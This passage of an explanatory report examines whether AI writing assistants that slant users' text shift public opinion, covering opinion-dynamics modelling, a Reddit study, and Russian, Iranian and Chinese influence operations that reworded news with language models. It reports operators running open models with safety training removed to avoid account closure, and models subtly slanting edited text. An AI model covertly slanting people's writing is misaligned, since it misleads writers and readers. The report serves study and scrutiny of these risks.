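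The evidence also comes largely from one group of researchers. Four of the five people who ran the 2023 experiment also worked on the 2026 ones, and Bhat's study reuses the 2023 data. The 2026 experiments repeat the original finding on five new topics with newer models and measure opinions better, but an independent replication would still be very useful.

Suppose a slanted assistant could change votes as easily as it changed opinions about social media, where one more person in ten gave the answer it was slanted toward. This assumption is generous, because political scientists have long found votes very hard to influence. Changing 20,000 votes would then require 200,000 Pennsylvanians to write about the election with the assistant shortly before voting. If they had instead used the assistant once, ten months earlier, and the effect had faded as it did after the conversations, it would take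 1.4 million people, in a state where about 7 million vote for president. Daily use might renew the effect before it fades, but these experiments tested only a single session.

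## Can small edits add up to a shift in public opinion?

An edited post can affect people who have never used a writing assistant. They read it, perhaps adjust their own view a little, and write posts that other people read. It is difficult to observe whether such small changes grow or fade as they spread, because researchers can't compare the same period with and without language models. They have studied the question using a mathematical model and data from Reddit, but the results are hard to reconcile.

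### Opinions as weighted averages

Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of how opinions spread that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In an older model, people keep replacing their opinion with an average of the opinions around them until they all agree. Friedkin and Johnsen assumed instead that people never entirely let go of the view they started with. Each opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and in every round each person updates theirs:

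new opinion = λ × (starting view) + (1 − λ) × (average of the opinions they see)

The number λ measures how stubborn the person is. If λ is 0.3, the new opinion is 30 percent the person's starting view and 70 percent an average of other people's posts. That average can give some people more weight than others.

Tsirtsis's team then put an editor between the people. If someone holds opinion x, readers see

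f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here m is the share of the original opinion that survives editing, and ν is the opinion the editor treats as neutral. A post at ν comes back unchanged, and every other post moves toward ν. If m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, a post at 0.2 becomes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, and a post at 0.9 becomes 0.86. "Neutral" is slightly misleading here, since 0.7 is clearly in favour.

With these numbers, each person's new opinion is 30 percent their own starting view, 56 percent what other people really think, and 14 percent ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the editor to an "invisible neighbor" whom everybody listens to and whose opinion never changes.

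### Why the shift can grow

Suppose that the average starting view is 0.4. Editing everyone's post once moves the average by (1 − m)(ν − 0.4) = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which is the one-off shift. People now read posts that average 0.46, and the average opinion rises to 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.46 = 0.442. Their next posts start from these new opinions, and the editor pushes those up too. The average climbs to 0.466, then 0.479, in ever smaller steps. It settles at the value a that one more round would leave unchanged. If a₀ is the average starting view, then

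a = λa₀ + (1 − λ)[ma + (1 − m)ν]

Solving for a gives

long-run shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off shift

The factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 1.59, so the long-run shift is about 0.095. A population that began moderately opposed ends up almost evenly balanced, at 0.495.

This formula holds only if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. Even then, the factor exceeds 1 only if m(1 − λ) > λ, which for m = 0.8 means λ must be below about 0.44. In a more stubborn population, the long-run shift is smaller than the one-off shift. The average also never passes ν.

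If only a random sample of people edit their posts, the average result is the same as if everyone used a weaker editor. The table uses the example's numbers and changes only the share of people who edit.

| Share of people who edit | One-off shift | Factor | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0006 | 2.32 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.006 | 2.23 | 0.013 |
| 60% | 0.036 | 1.82 | 0.066 |
| 100% | 0.060 | 1.59 | 0.095 |

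The amplification factor is highest where the shift is smallest, so a large factor can accompany a change in opinion too small for anyone to notice.

### Simulations on a Twitter network

Influence on a real network is very uneven, and a real editor's effect on a post's score isn't linear. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore also ran simulations on part of Twitter's follower network, with 81,306 users and nearly 1.8 million connections. They modeled the editor by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of posts before and after Gemma 3 12B edited them. A randomly chosen share of users edited every post, while the rest never edited. Users' opinions started out clustered around 0.25 or 0.75 and developed over 100 rounds.

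In the main abortion simulation, 40 percent of users started out in favour and stubbornness averaged 0.3. Without editing, average opinion stayed against abortion. It became more favourable as more users edited their posts, because Gemma's edits lean that way. When the simulation used the editing curves for other topics, average opinion also tended to end up further in the direction of Gemma's edits.

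The largest amplification across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinion was 8.9 times the one-off shift. It also comes from the abortion simulations, with 60 percent of users editing. The shift grew as users became less stubborn, and was greatest when the two sides were nearly equal and the editor favoured the slightly smaller one. In the straight-line formula, the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.3 when λ is 0.3. Reaching 8.9 would take a λ of about 0.1, so that people's starting views counted for only a tenth of their opinions. This limit doesn't strictly apply to the simulations, but it suggests that the users in that simulation were extremely impressionable.

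Gemma turned 16.6 percent of the tweets against abortion into supportive ones, compared with 5.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, so opinion would presumably shift less in a network of Luna users.

In one variant of the simulation, people with strong opinions were less likely to use the editor, and the average opinion moved further in the editor's direction. This is odd because lower use by these people ought to weaken the editor's influence. The paper doesn't explain the result.

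### How realistic is the model?

According to Friedkin and a colleague, cited in *Countering Election Sway* (2025), the underlying model is the only one of its kind that researchers have tested in a consistent series of experiments on people. But the studies that Tsirtsis's team cites to support the model include work on small groups, book clubs and the negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. The model may fit social media less well, because people scrolling through a feed ignore most of it, whereas members of a book club listen to one another for hours.

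People in the model are also very easy to influence. With λ at 0.3, someone who starts at 0.25 and sees posts averaging 0.46 moves to 0.40 in a single round. That is several times the shift that Bai and colleagues found when they tested persuasive messages on readers. The comparison would be fairer if a round stood for months of reading, but the model doesn't specify how long a round lasts. It therefore can't predict whether the shift would take a month or a decade, or whether a war or a recession would have a larger effect on opinion first.

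The simulations assume that all users share one editor, so everyone's edits lean the same way. Mixing providers would often not cancel this lean, because the nine models that Tsirtsis's team tested mostly leaned the same way. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* similarly found that Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT changed readers' impressions of writers in the same direction on 18 of 20 qualities, such as confidence and clarity. But those three models made both sides sound more extreme, which need not move the average opinion.

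Readers in the model take every edited post at face value and never learn to do otherwise. Real readers may well do the same in the short run, because further experiments in the same study found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and that the language models' text persuaded them more when it distorted the writer more. Over the years, readers could learn to discount the edits, as employers discount the praise they expect in letters of recommendation. People who expect every post to sound ten points keener than its author can subtract the ten points.

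The weakest step is treating a classifier's score as an opinion. A score can rise just because a post is worded more plainly, as with the Clinton supporter's request for fewer emails, but the simulations would treat the rise as a real change in the opinion that followers see. They amplify a measurement error just as they amplify a real lean, so the amplified figure is no more reliable than the original. Tsirtsis and colleagues themselves call for human raters and a large study of users on a real platform.

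The model could also understate the shift in opinion, because it assumes that editing a post never changes its author's mind. The experiments with autocomplete suggest that writing with a slanted assistant can change the writer's views.

### Falling silent

The opinions people express can shift even if nobody changes their mind. In Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence theory, people who feel outnumbered stay quiet for fear of isolation, and their silence discourages others on their side from speaking. Slanted editing could start this process by making one side look larger than it is.

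Suppose that 500 people in favour of gun control and 500 against it each publish one post, and that an editor turns one in five of the opposing posts into supportive ones, about the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna. If nobody checks the result, readers see 600 posts in favour and 400 against. If a tenth of the opponents then feel outnumbered and stop posting, readers see 590 posts in favour and 360 against, which raises the share in favour from 60 to 62 percent. If half of the opponents stop, it rises to 73 percent. The spiral therefore adds much to the effect of the edits only if many opponents stop posting when they feel outnumbered.

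Montgomery College's *Spiral of Silence*, a textbook chapter, uses Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s to illustrate the pressure to conform. Groups of students compared the lengths of lines, and Asch had coached all but one student in each group. When the coached students all gave the same wrong answer, the remaining student tended to go along with it, sometimes even when the lines differed by seven inches. But that student faced a unanimous group in the same room, whereas someone whose feed runs 60 to 40 against their view still sees many people who share it.

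Researchers have often tested whether people speak up more when they think others agree with them, and *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combines 66 such studies. There is much less evidence that silence then leads to more silence. Matthes points out in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* that few studies have followed this process over time. In his own study, he surveyed the same people three times about unemployment and did find evidence of the process.

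Much of the research on people staying silent online measures what they say they would post, which may differ from what they do post. The research also gives some reason to doubt that a hostile majority always silences people. Commenters seem more willing to speak when other commenters agree with them, but also when opinion polls show that the public disagrees with them. Editing changes the comments but not the polls, so anyone who follows polls can check the impression they get from their feed.

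Polishing could also work against the spiral by making hesitant people sound more confident. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports that polishing raised perceived confidence by about 18 points for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unusually unconfident, but by fewer than three for those who already seemed very confident. If people with the minority opinion are more hesitant, they would benefit most.

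### Reddit after ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in real discussions on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, by comparing the three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with the three months after. To allow for seasonal changes, they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. Their data include 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors.

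The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by looking for phrases that one party had used more than the other in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" counts as liberal, for instance, and "gas prices" as conservative. They then classed commenters as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning by the average score of their comments between June and the start of December 2021.

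Wang and colleagues estimate that, after ChatGPT's release, liberal-leaning authors' comments became 0.0030 more liberal and conservative-leaning authors' comments 0.0026 more conservative. Hostility fell on both sides. They call the change in slant substantial because it would move a typical comment into the most partisan 30 percent on its side, but it would do so only because most comments score close to zero. The change is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

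The researchers attribute the effect to echoing. Language models tend to agree with whatever text they receive, so a person who asks one for a reply may get one that agrees with the original post. Such replies reinforce shared views among people on the same side and soften disagreement between opponents. The reinforcement outweighs the softening because people mostly talk to their own side. In the data, replies that the researchers classed as AI-assisted did move further toward the stance of the post they answered than other replies did.

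### How the study infers AI use

Wang and colleagues could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they relied on signs such as long comments, passive verbs and predictable wording. They also used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, which estimates the probability that a person wrote a text. For their analysis of replies, they classed the 30 percent of comments with the lowest probabilities as AI-assisted. This method would label 30 percent of comments as AI-assisted even if nobody had used AI.

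The detector's scores are also hard to believe. It gave the median comment only a 16.5 percent probability of being human, although about three quarters of the period studied came before ChatGPT existed. One comment was certainly AI-assisted, because its author introduced it as ChatGPT's view, but it scored 13 percent, only slightly below the median.

Other researchers have found far less machine-written text on Reddit. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, counted only comments of at least 250 tokens that their detector flagged with very high confidence. The share in r/politics peaked at 1.28 percent in September 2023. This estimate is deliberately low and could miss lightly polished text. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a different detector and found that the rate on Reddit rose after ChatGPT's release but stayed lower than on Medium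 and Quora.

If 1 percent of comments were AI-assisted, each would have to be 0.3 more partisan to move the average by 0.003. That is more than eight standard deviations, which is not credible. Even if 10 percent were AI-assisted, each would have to be almost a full standard deviation more partisan.

The echo may have a simpler explanation. The comments classed as AI-assisted are longer than the rest, so they are more likely to contain one of the listed phrases. A reply to a post about gun violence will probably mention gun violence, and the method scores that phrase as liberal even if the writer opposes gun control. The slant scores are also weak evidence of anyone's politics. Wang's team compared them with seven automatic classifiers of political slant, and the closest match explained about 0.1 percent of the variation. The scores assign 3.5 million comments to conservative-leaning authors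 and 2.2 million to liberal-leaning ones, although the forum is known for leaning left.

### Did the two sides move apart?

The reported effect is a difference between two years. Adding up the study's coefficients gives the change in each year. A negative number means comments became more liberal, and "occasional" authors are those outside the most active tenth.

| Authors | Change after 30 November 2021 | Change after 30 November 2022 | Reported effect of ChatGPT |
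|---|---|---|---|
| All liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| All conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Occasional liberal-leaning | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Occasional conservative-leaning | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

Slant hardly changed after ChatGPT's release. Almost all of the effect comes from the year before, when both sides drifted toward the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the earlier trend rather than an absolute move apart, but their title and abstract do not make this clear.

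The drift in 2021 probably comes from how the researchers sorted the authors. Someone who happened to write "gun violence" twice that autumn counted as liberal-leaning. In the following months that person wrote about other things, and their average fell back toward zero, an effect called regression to the mean. It affects the 2021 comparison, but not the one for 2022, because only the 2021 comparison includes months from the sorting period (its "before" months, September to November 2021).

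Chance affects an average more when it is based on few comments, so regression to the mean should be strongest among people who seldom post, and the study finds the largest effect in that group. Wang's team interprets this as a sign of AI use, because their comments also became longer and less human-looking relative to the year before. But in absolute terms, the group's comments did not get longer after ChatGPT's release, and the detector rated them as slightly more human.

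In other checks, the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out earlier. When they moved the date back by a year, the two sides appeared to converge about as much as they had appeared to diverge with the real date. The researchers take this as evidence against a long-running trend toward polarisation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that autumn 2021 was unusual.

The evidence for a fall in hostility is stronger. Hostility was flat in 2021 and dropped on both sides after November 2022, though only by about 0.004, or 0.035 standard deviations. The drop also appeared in comments that the researchers classed as human, and it was larger among the most active authors, who showed the fewest signs of using AI. Wang's team suggests that polite AI-assisted comments made the whole forum more polite, but that would be a large effect for so few comments in three months. The United States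 also held midterm elections on 8 November 2022, and people may have calmed down after the campaign. The researchers tested whether the election explained the change in slant, but they report no such test for hostility.

### Moving together or moving apart

If the Reddit result were right, it would contradict the model, because an editor with a fixed ν cannot push two camps apart. Suppose supporters start at 0.75, opponents at 0.25, and each camp reads only its own posts. With λ, m and ν as before, supporters end at 0.73 and opponents at 0.39, so the gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.34. If the camps mix freely, both move up by the same amount.

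The model doesn't cover echoing, because f depends only on the writer's opinion. To include it, the edited opinion would also have to depend on the post the writer is answering. An editor that echoes could move the camps further apart without changing the average opinion, so a study that measured only the average would miss the effect.

Comments can become more extreme but less hostile without echoing. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, readers found AI-assisted paragraphs more extreme but less angry (by 3.7 points out of 100), even though nobody was replying to anyone. It is therefore quite plausible that heavy use of writing assistants would produce the pattern Wang's team describes, although the Reddit data don't show that it had done so by early 2023.

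The data also don't show a spiral of silence. Between autumn and winter, the most active authors on both sides cut back their commenting by similar amounts, about 2.3 comments a month for liberal-leaning authors and 2.6 for conservative-leaning ones. If one side had begun to feel outnumbered, its commenting should have dropped more than the other side's.

A platform could run a much better test. LinkedIn, for instance, presumably knows which posts its former editing button changed and what some of the drafts said. It could directly measure how the edits shifted the opinions expressed, then check whether people who had read many edited posts later wrote differently from those who had read few.

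## Who has used rewording for propaganda, and did it work?

The best-documented use of rewording for propaganda is by a network of fake news websites run from Russia. Its operators took articles from real news outlets, had a language model rewrite them with a slant, and sometimes published their instructions to the model by mistake. Other campaigns have used models to translate or polish articles.

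There is good evidence on how much text propaganda campaigns produce by rewording, fair evidence on whether that text persuades its readers, and almost none on whether it changes public opinion. A campaign can produce text cheaply without persuading its readers, or persuade them but have too few to affect public opinion.

### DCWeekly changes its method

In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University revealed that DCWeekly, which looked like an American news site, belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site had a professional design, constant updates and invented journalists. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had already collected almost everything on it. Their paper, *Generative propaganda* (2025), analyses the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023, about 94 a day.

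Until 20 September, the operators copied articles word for word, changing little except the name of the source. Most came from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. From that day on, the wording was new, so searching for a sentence no longer turned up the original. Wack and colleagues could still match many articles to a source, because the facts, quotations and pictures were the same. The sources were now mainly Fox News and Russian state media. One article from 20 September carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

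Other leftover notes described the slant, in one case as favouring Republicans and Trump and showing Democrats and Biden in a negative light. The operators also had a model score possible source articles for importance. It gave 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency, on the grounds that the story could affect trust in government.

### More articles from more sources

After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that drop as the baseline. Comparing the weeks just before and after the switch would have made the rise look larger.

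The ease of rewriting can't be the whole explanation for the rise, because copying an article takes even less work than having a model rewrite it. The operators may have automated other steps at the same time, such as choosing the articles, and they may also have had more money or staff. Wack and colleagues could not see the site's costs and acknowledge that something else may have changed. Their before-and-after comparison of one site shows that output rose when the site began using the model, but not how much of the rise the model caused. They had no control, such as a similar site that kept copying through the same months.

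The clearer benefit of the model was that it gave the operators more sources to choose from. Someone who copies articles has to find ones that already have the right slant and language. With a model, the operators could translate Russian articles into English and add cynicism to mainstream reports.

The site's subjects also changed. An automatic classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 for whether it mentioned guns, and the average score rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The average score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The war between Israel and Hamas began in October, but both scores still rose after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted more crime stories, or Fox News may run more of them than the site's earlier sources.

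Wack and colleagues also report that the articles covered nearly twice as diverse a range of topics. Their measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i, out of 28 topics. An article about one topic scores 0, and an article that mixes several scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55 percent, which is not close to a doubling. More importantly, this average measures how many topics each article mixes, not how many the site covers. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score 0, and so would a site with 28 articles about guns. The change of sources is therefore better evidence than the entropy that the site's range widened.

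### Did the articles remain persuasive?

To find out whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. They asked 880 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Credibility ratings differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a p-value of 0.51. This implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.05, so a large loss of credibility is unlikely.

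That interval allows for differences between readers but not between articles. With only ten articles from each period, one or two unusually convincing ones could hide a real difference. The survey also compared articles that people had written for outlets like RT and The Gateway Pundit with reworded articles from other sources, rather than comparing any article with its own reworded version. The result shows whether the site became less convincing after the switch, which is what an operator would want to know, but not how rewording affects a particular article.

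The survey largely repeated an earlier experiment in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which compared real articles by foreign propagandists with articles GPT-3 wrote on the same themes. Americans who read GPT-3's articles became much more likely to agree with the propagandists' claims. But GPT-3 was writing new articles, and its instructions came from researchers. Wack and colleagues add that a working propaganda site, whose operators carelessly published the model's notes, got similar results from rewording.

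Both experiments suggest that a model can match the persuasiveness of ordinary propaganda, at least when researchers ask people to read it. GPT-3 is very weak by 2026 standards, so a propagandist with a current model could probably do at least as well.

### The instructions in CopyCop's articles

CopyCop is the security company Recorded Future's name for a network of websites with titles such as *The Boston Times*, *Miami Chronicle* and *London Crier*. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) counted more than 19,000 articles on these sites by March 2024. Most of the sites posted on similar schedules, apparently publishing new articles automatically every hour. If a person needed 20 minutes to rewrite or translate each article, 19,000 would take over 6,300 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

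DCWeekly and CopyCop are the same operation, so evidence from CopyCop shows what the people behind DCWeekly did next and is not a second, independent case. Twelve websites reported their traffic to one private counter, which listed DCWeekly as site number 1. DCWeekly also shared security certificates with other parts of the network. The reported owner is John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016. He said he owned the newer sites but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation. The count of 19,000 articles excludes DCWeekly's own.

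The investigators found one instruction in more than 90 articles on a site called Great British Geopolitics. It told the model to rewrite an article "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration" and in favour of working-class French citizens. The originals came from the French newspaper *La Croix* and the broadcaster TV5Monde. A note in another article listed who should look good, including Trump, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Russia, and who should look bad, including Biden, NATO and big corporations, and mentioned a cynical tone toward the US government. A third note, below a translated article from the Russian site Gazeta.ru, said that the model had used a conservative tone at the user's request.

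These instructions ask for a change of stance as well as tone, but they remain only in articles where the operators forgot to delete them. The other articles may have had different instructions, or none about politics.

### Moving to their own models

The network grew quickly after its exposure. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) reports that the network registered 120 new websites between 10 and 12 May 2024, starting the day after the first report came out. It took articles from other outlets within 24 hours of publication and attributed the rewritten versions to more than 1,000 invented journalists. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that in 2025 the network added at least 200 more sites, besides 94 aimed at the German election in February, and began publishing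 in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

By then the operators were very likely running their own models, probably versions of Meta's Llama 3 whose safety training other developers had removed. The US Treasury and *The Washington Post* have reported that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, helped pay for the servers. Dougan complained at a Moscow conference in January 2025 that Western models were biased against Russian news. Running a model on their own server also means that no company can close the operators' account.

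Removing safety training can make a model worse at following instructions, and the likely models are small, with about 8 billion parameters. One site published a model's reply that it could not open websites and would rely on what it knew up to January 2023. Another published a reply describing the source text as unclear and requesting more context. Both replies were failures at the task rather than refusals over its political purpose, and nobody checked the text before it went online.

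Dougan said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on. Such fine-tuning could make political instructions in the prompt unnecessary, but the leftover text on CopyCop's sites shows only ordinary prompting.

### Who read the reworded articles?

Hardly anyone seems to have shared the network's AI-generated articles. In June 2024, Recorded Future found "little to no amplification" of the new articles on social media. A year later, its analysts examined 35 new sites aimed at Americans and found that only six had carried one of the network's invented stories or come up on social media.

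A separate Russian network, Doppelganger, also attracted few readers. In 2023 it set up a site called Election Watch, which summarised unfavourable news about Biden, apparently with a language model's help. CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* reports that posts linking to the network's articles got a handful of views each.

CopyCop's invented stories did much better than its reworded articles. DCWeekly helped spread a false claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. In April 2024, a fake London site claimed that Zelensky had bought King Charles's former home, and one post about the claim got more than 250,000 views in a day. The 19,000 reworded articles would have needed about 13 views each, on average, to match that post.

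People mostly wrote these stories by hand, and the sites ran reworded news to look like newspapers. Wack and colleagues call this news a backdrop. If so, the lack of sharing is not necessarily a failure, since somebody who follows a link to a story about yachts only has to see a page that looks active and normal. Nobody seems to have tested whether the backdrop makes people more likely to believe the false stories. An experiment could show people the same false story on a site full of news and on an almost empty one, then ask whether they believed it.

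Invented stories are sometimes reworded too. In June 2025, a CopyCop site called Silver City News ran an "exclusive" about planned Russian strikes on Ukrainian cities, supposedly based on leaked NATO intelligence. The article ended with a note that "this rewrite" aimed to be clear and concise and that its tone was objective. Someone had evidently run an invented story through a model to make it sound more like news. Other pro-Russian networks then spread the article.

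Recorded Future suggests that the articles may also be meant for search engines and language models, which may pick up and repeat a claim that appears on thousands of pages. Dougan has spoken openly of influencing models in this way. This aim would explain why CopyCop publishes so many articles that few people read. Recorded Future does not measure how far CopyCop has succeeded.

### Articles in other people's publications

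Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence campaigns for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps such campaigns write more and translate better but does not solve their main problem of getting the text to people in a credible way. A propagandist without an audience can try to reach someone else's.

A Chinese campaign dealt with this problem partly by paying for placement. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) describes how the campaign translated long articles critical of the United States into Spanish and placed them on Latin American news sites, some as sponsored content. Nimmo said that, as far as OpenAI knew, no Chinese campaign had done this before.

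OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes the clearest case from 2026, an Iranian group that wrote to editors as seven journalists who did not exist. The group used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to draft the emails offering them. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The group also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

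The Iranian group's method was the reverse of CopyCop's. Its articles presumably had a slant already, so it needed a model only to produce fluent English that an editor would accept. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of Wack's co-authors, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that such a group would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. That is plausible, though some of the outlets were not hard to get into. One invented journalist posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without staff review. The British outlet Middle East Monitor is a better example, since it published at least 21 articles by four of the false authors.

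The Russian campaign in the same report hardly used rewording. Its operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and sometimes to forge documents.

Some operators still copy articles instead of rewording them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the "International Burke Institute", a supposed group of experts in Israel that accounts in Russia promoted with posts written by ChatGPT. The investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, some of them under the wrong author's name. DCWeekly gave up copying in 2023, but it evidently still works for filling a website that few people will read closely.

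Rewording could be more useful to campaigns that post one message from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that propagandists repeat claims because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Identical posts look coordinated, but a model can word each one differently so that the message looks like the opinion of many people. CopyCop's helpers do not seem to have reworded their posts. In 2025, two influencers who regularly share the network's stories posted the same text, word for word, within 20 minutes of each other.

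### How far the campaigns spread

Investigators often rate such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far material spreads beyond its starting point. Category 3 material appears on several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences. The ratings below come from OpenAI and Recorded Future. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports the three ratings for the October campaigns.

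| Material | What the model did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian comments on social media | Wrote them | 2 |
| Burke Institute | Wrote posts promoting the website | Low 3 |
| CopyCop's invented stories | Rewrote the news around them | Usually 3 or 4, sometimes 5 |
| Iranian articles in online publications | Polished them | 4 |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Mostly wrote internal reports | 5 |

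The ratings depend much more on where the material appeared than on what the model did. OpenAI also found, across the 30 campaigns it has exposed since 2024, that material in real news outlets tended to spread further than posts from fake accounts. Polishing may have helped the Iranian articles get into such outlets, so rewording can increase a campaign's reach indirectly.

A campaign can reach a high category without changing many people's minds. The Russian campaign was rated category 5 largely because of one forged email, which told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right member of the European Parliament reacted, but may well have already held the same view of Bandera's admirers. OpenAI also warns that the operators claimed credit for events they had nothing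 to do with.

A campaign's total effect on opinion is roughly

articles × readers per article × average shift per reader

After DCWeekly switched to rewording, it published 2.4 times as many articles. Judging by the survey, how much the articles shifted each reader's opinion changed little. Nobody has published the number of readers. If the same visitors read as much as before, each article would have fewer readers and the total effect would stay the same.

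The survey also can't give a realistic figure for the shift, because researchers paid participants to read an article and questioned them immediately afterwards. Someone who comes across the article online may stop after the headline or already agree with it.

None of these investigations measured opinion among the people the campaigns reached. DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion is still in question. The reworded articles probably had very little effect, given how few people shared them. The yacht story is more worrying because it reached members of Congress during a debate over aid to Ukraine, but it spread because somebody had invented a good story.

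## In which settings is the editing hardest to notice?

Investigators could read CopyCop's instructions because its operators left them in the articles. Companies that build rewording into ordinary products seldom make that mistake, and their users have less reason to be suspicious. A slant in such a product can last for years if nobody can see it.

### What gives an edit away

Editing is easiest to notice when readers can compare the text with the original, or at least with another version. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) examines Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the company xAI's language model. Wikipedia reports in a neutral tone that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Grokipedia's version opens by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier estimated the probability that each sentence's author supports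 conservatives, and gave almost 0 for Wikipedia's and almost 1 for Grokipedia's. The classifier is surely too confident, since a critic of DeWine could have written the same words. But the extra phrase is obvious when the two sentences are side by side, and someone reading only Grokipedia would probably take it for background.

Having writers review the new version is a weaker safeguard. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, writers seldom edited the model's paragraph, and most of their edits were minor. They approved text that made their politics seem more extreme, though they disliked such changes in principle. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the acceptability of a model doing this at 35 on average, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer.

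The editing is also easier to notice when readers can see that a model was involved, and when the company publishes the instructions it gives the model. A label shows readers that the text may have changed, but not in which direction. Outsiders who have the instructions can run the same process on texts they choose.

The size of the slant matters too. For an outsider who can compare each text with its original, the sample-size formula for groups of readers becomes

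n = 8σ²/d²

pairs, where d is the average shift and σ is now the standard deviation of the individual shifts. If the shifts scatter by 15 points around an average of 2, that means 8 × 225/4 = 450 pairs. If the average is 20 points, five pairs are enough.

### Eight settings compared

| Setting | Who can compare the two versions? | Does the writer review the new one? | Do readers see that a model was involved? | Are the instructions public? | Where would a slant show? |
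|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestions | Nobody, since there is no finished draft | Yes, a phrase at a time | No | No | Across many writers |
| "Improve my post" buttons | The writer and the platform | Yes, before posting | Usually not | No | Across many posts, unless the stance flips |
| Message-tone tools | The writer | Yes, before sending | Usually not | No | Across many private messages |
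| Translation | People who read both languages | Only if the author is one of them | Often | No | In one sentence, if somebody checks it |
| AI-written headlines | Anyone who opens the article | No | Not in Google's search test | No | In one headline if it is wrong, across many if it leans |
| Review summaries | Anyone willing to read all the reviews | No | Yes | No | In a handful of summaries |
| "Explain this post" on X | Anyone, since the post is on the screen | No | Yes | Yes | In about 65 posts on each side |
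| Personal agents | The user, if the agent asks first | Only if approval is switched on | Usually not | No | Across many private messages |

Only the last entries for review summaries and X are based on measurements of a specific product. Those for inline suggestions and polish buttons draw on experiments with models that researchers set up themselves. The entry for headlines draws on reported cases, and the rest is inferred from how the products work.

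### Tools that sit beside the writer

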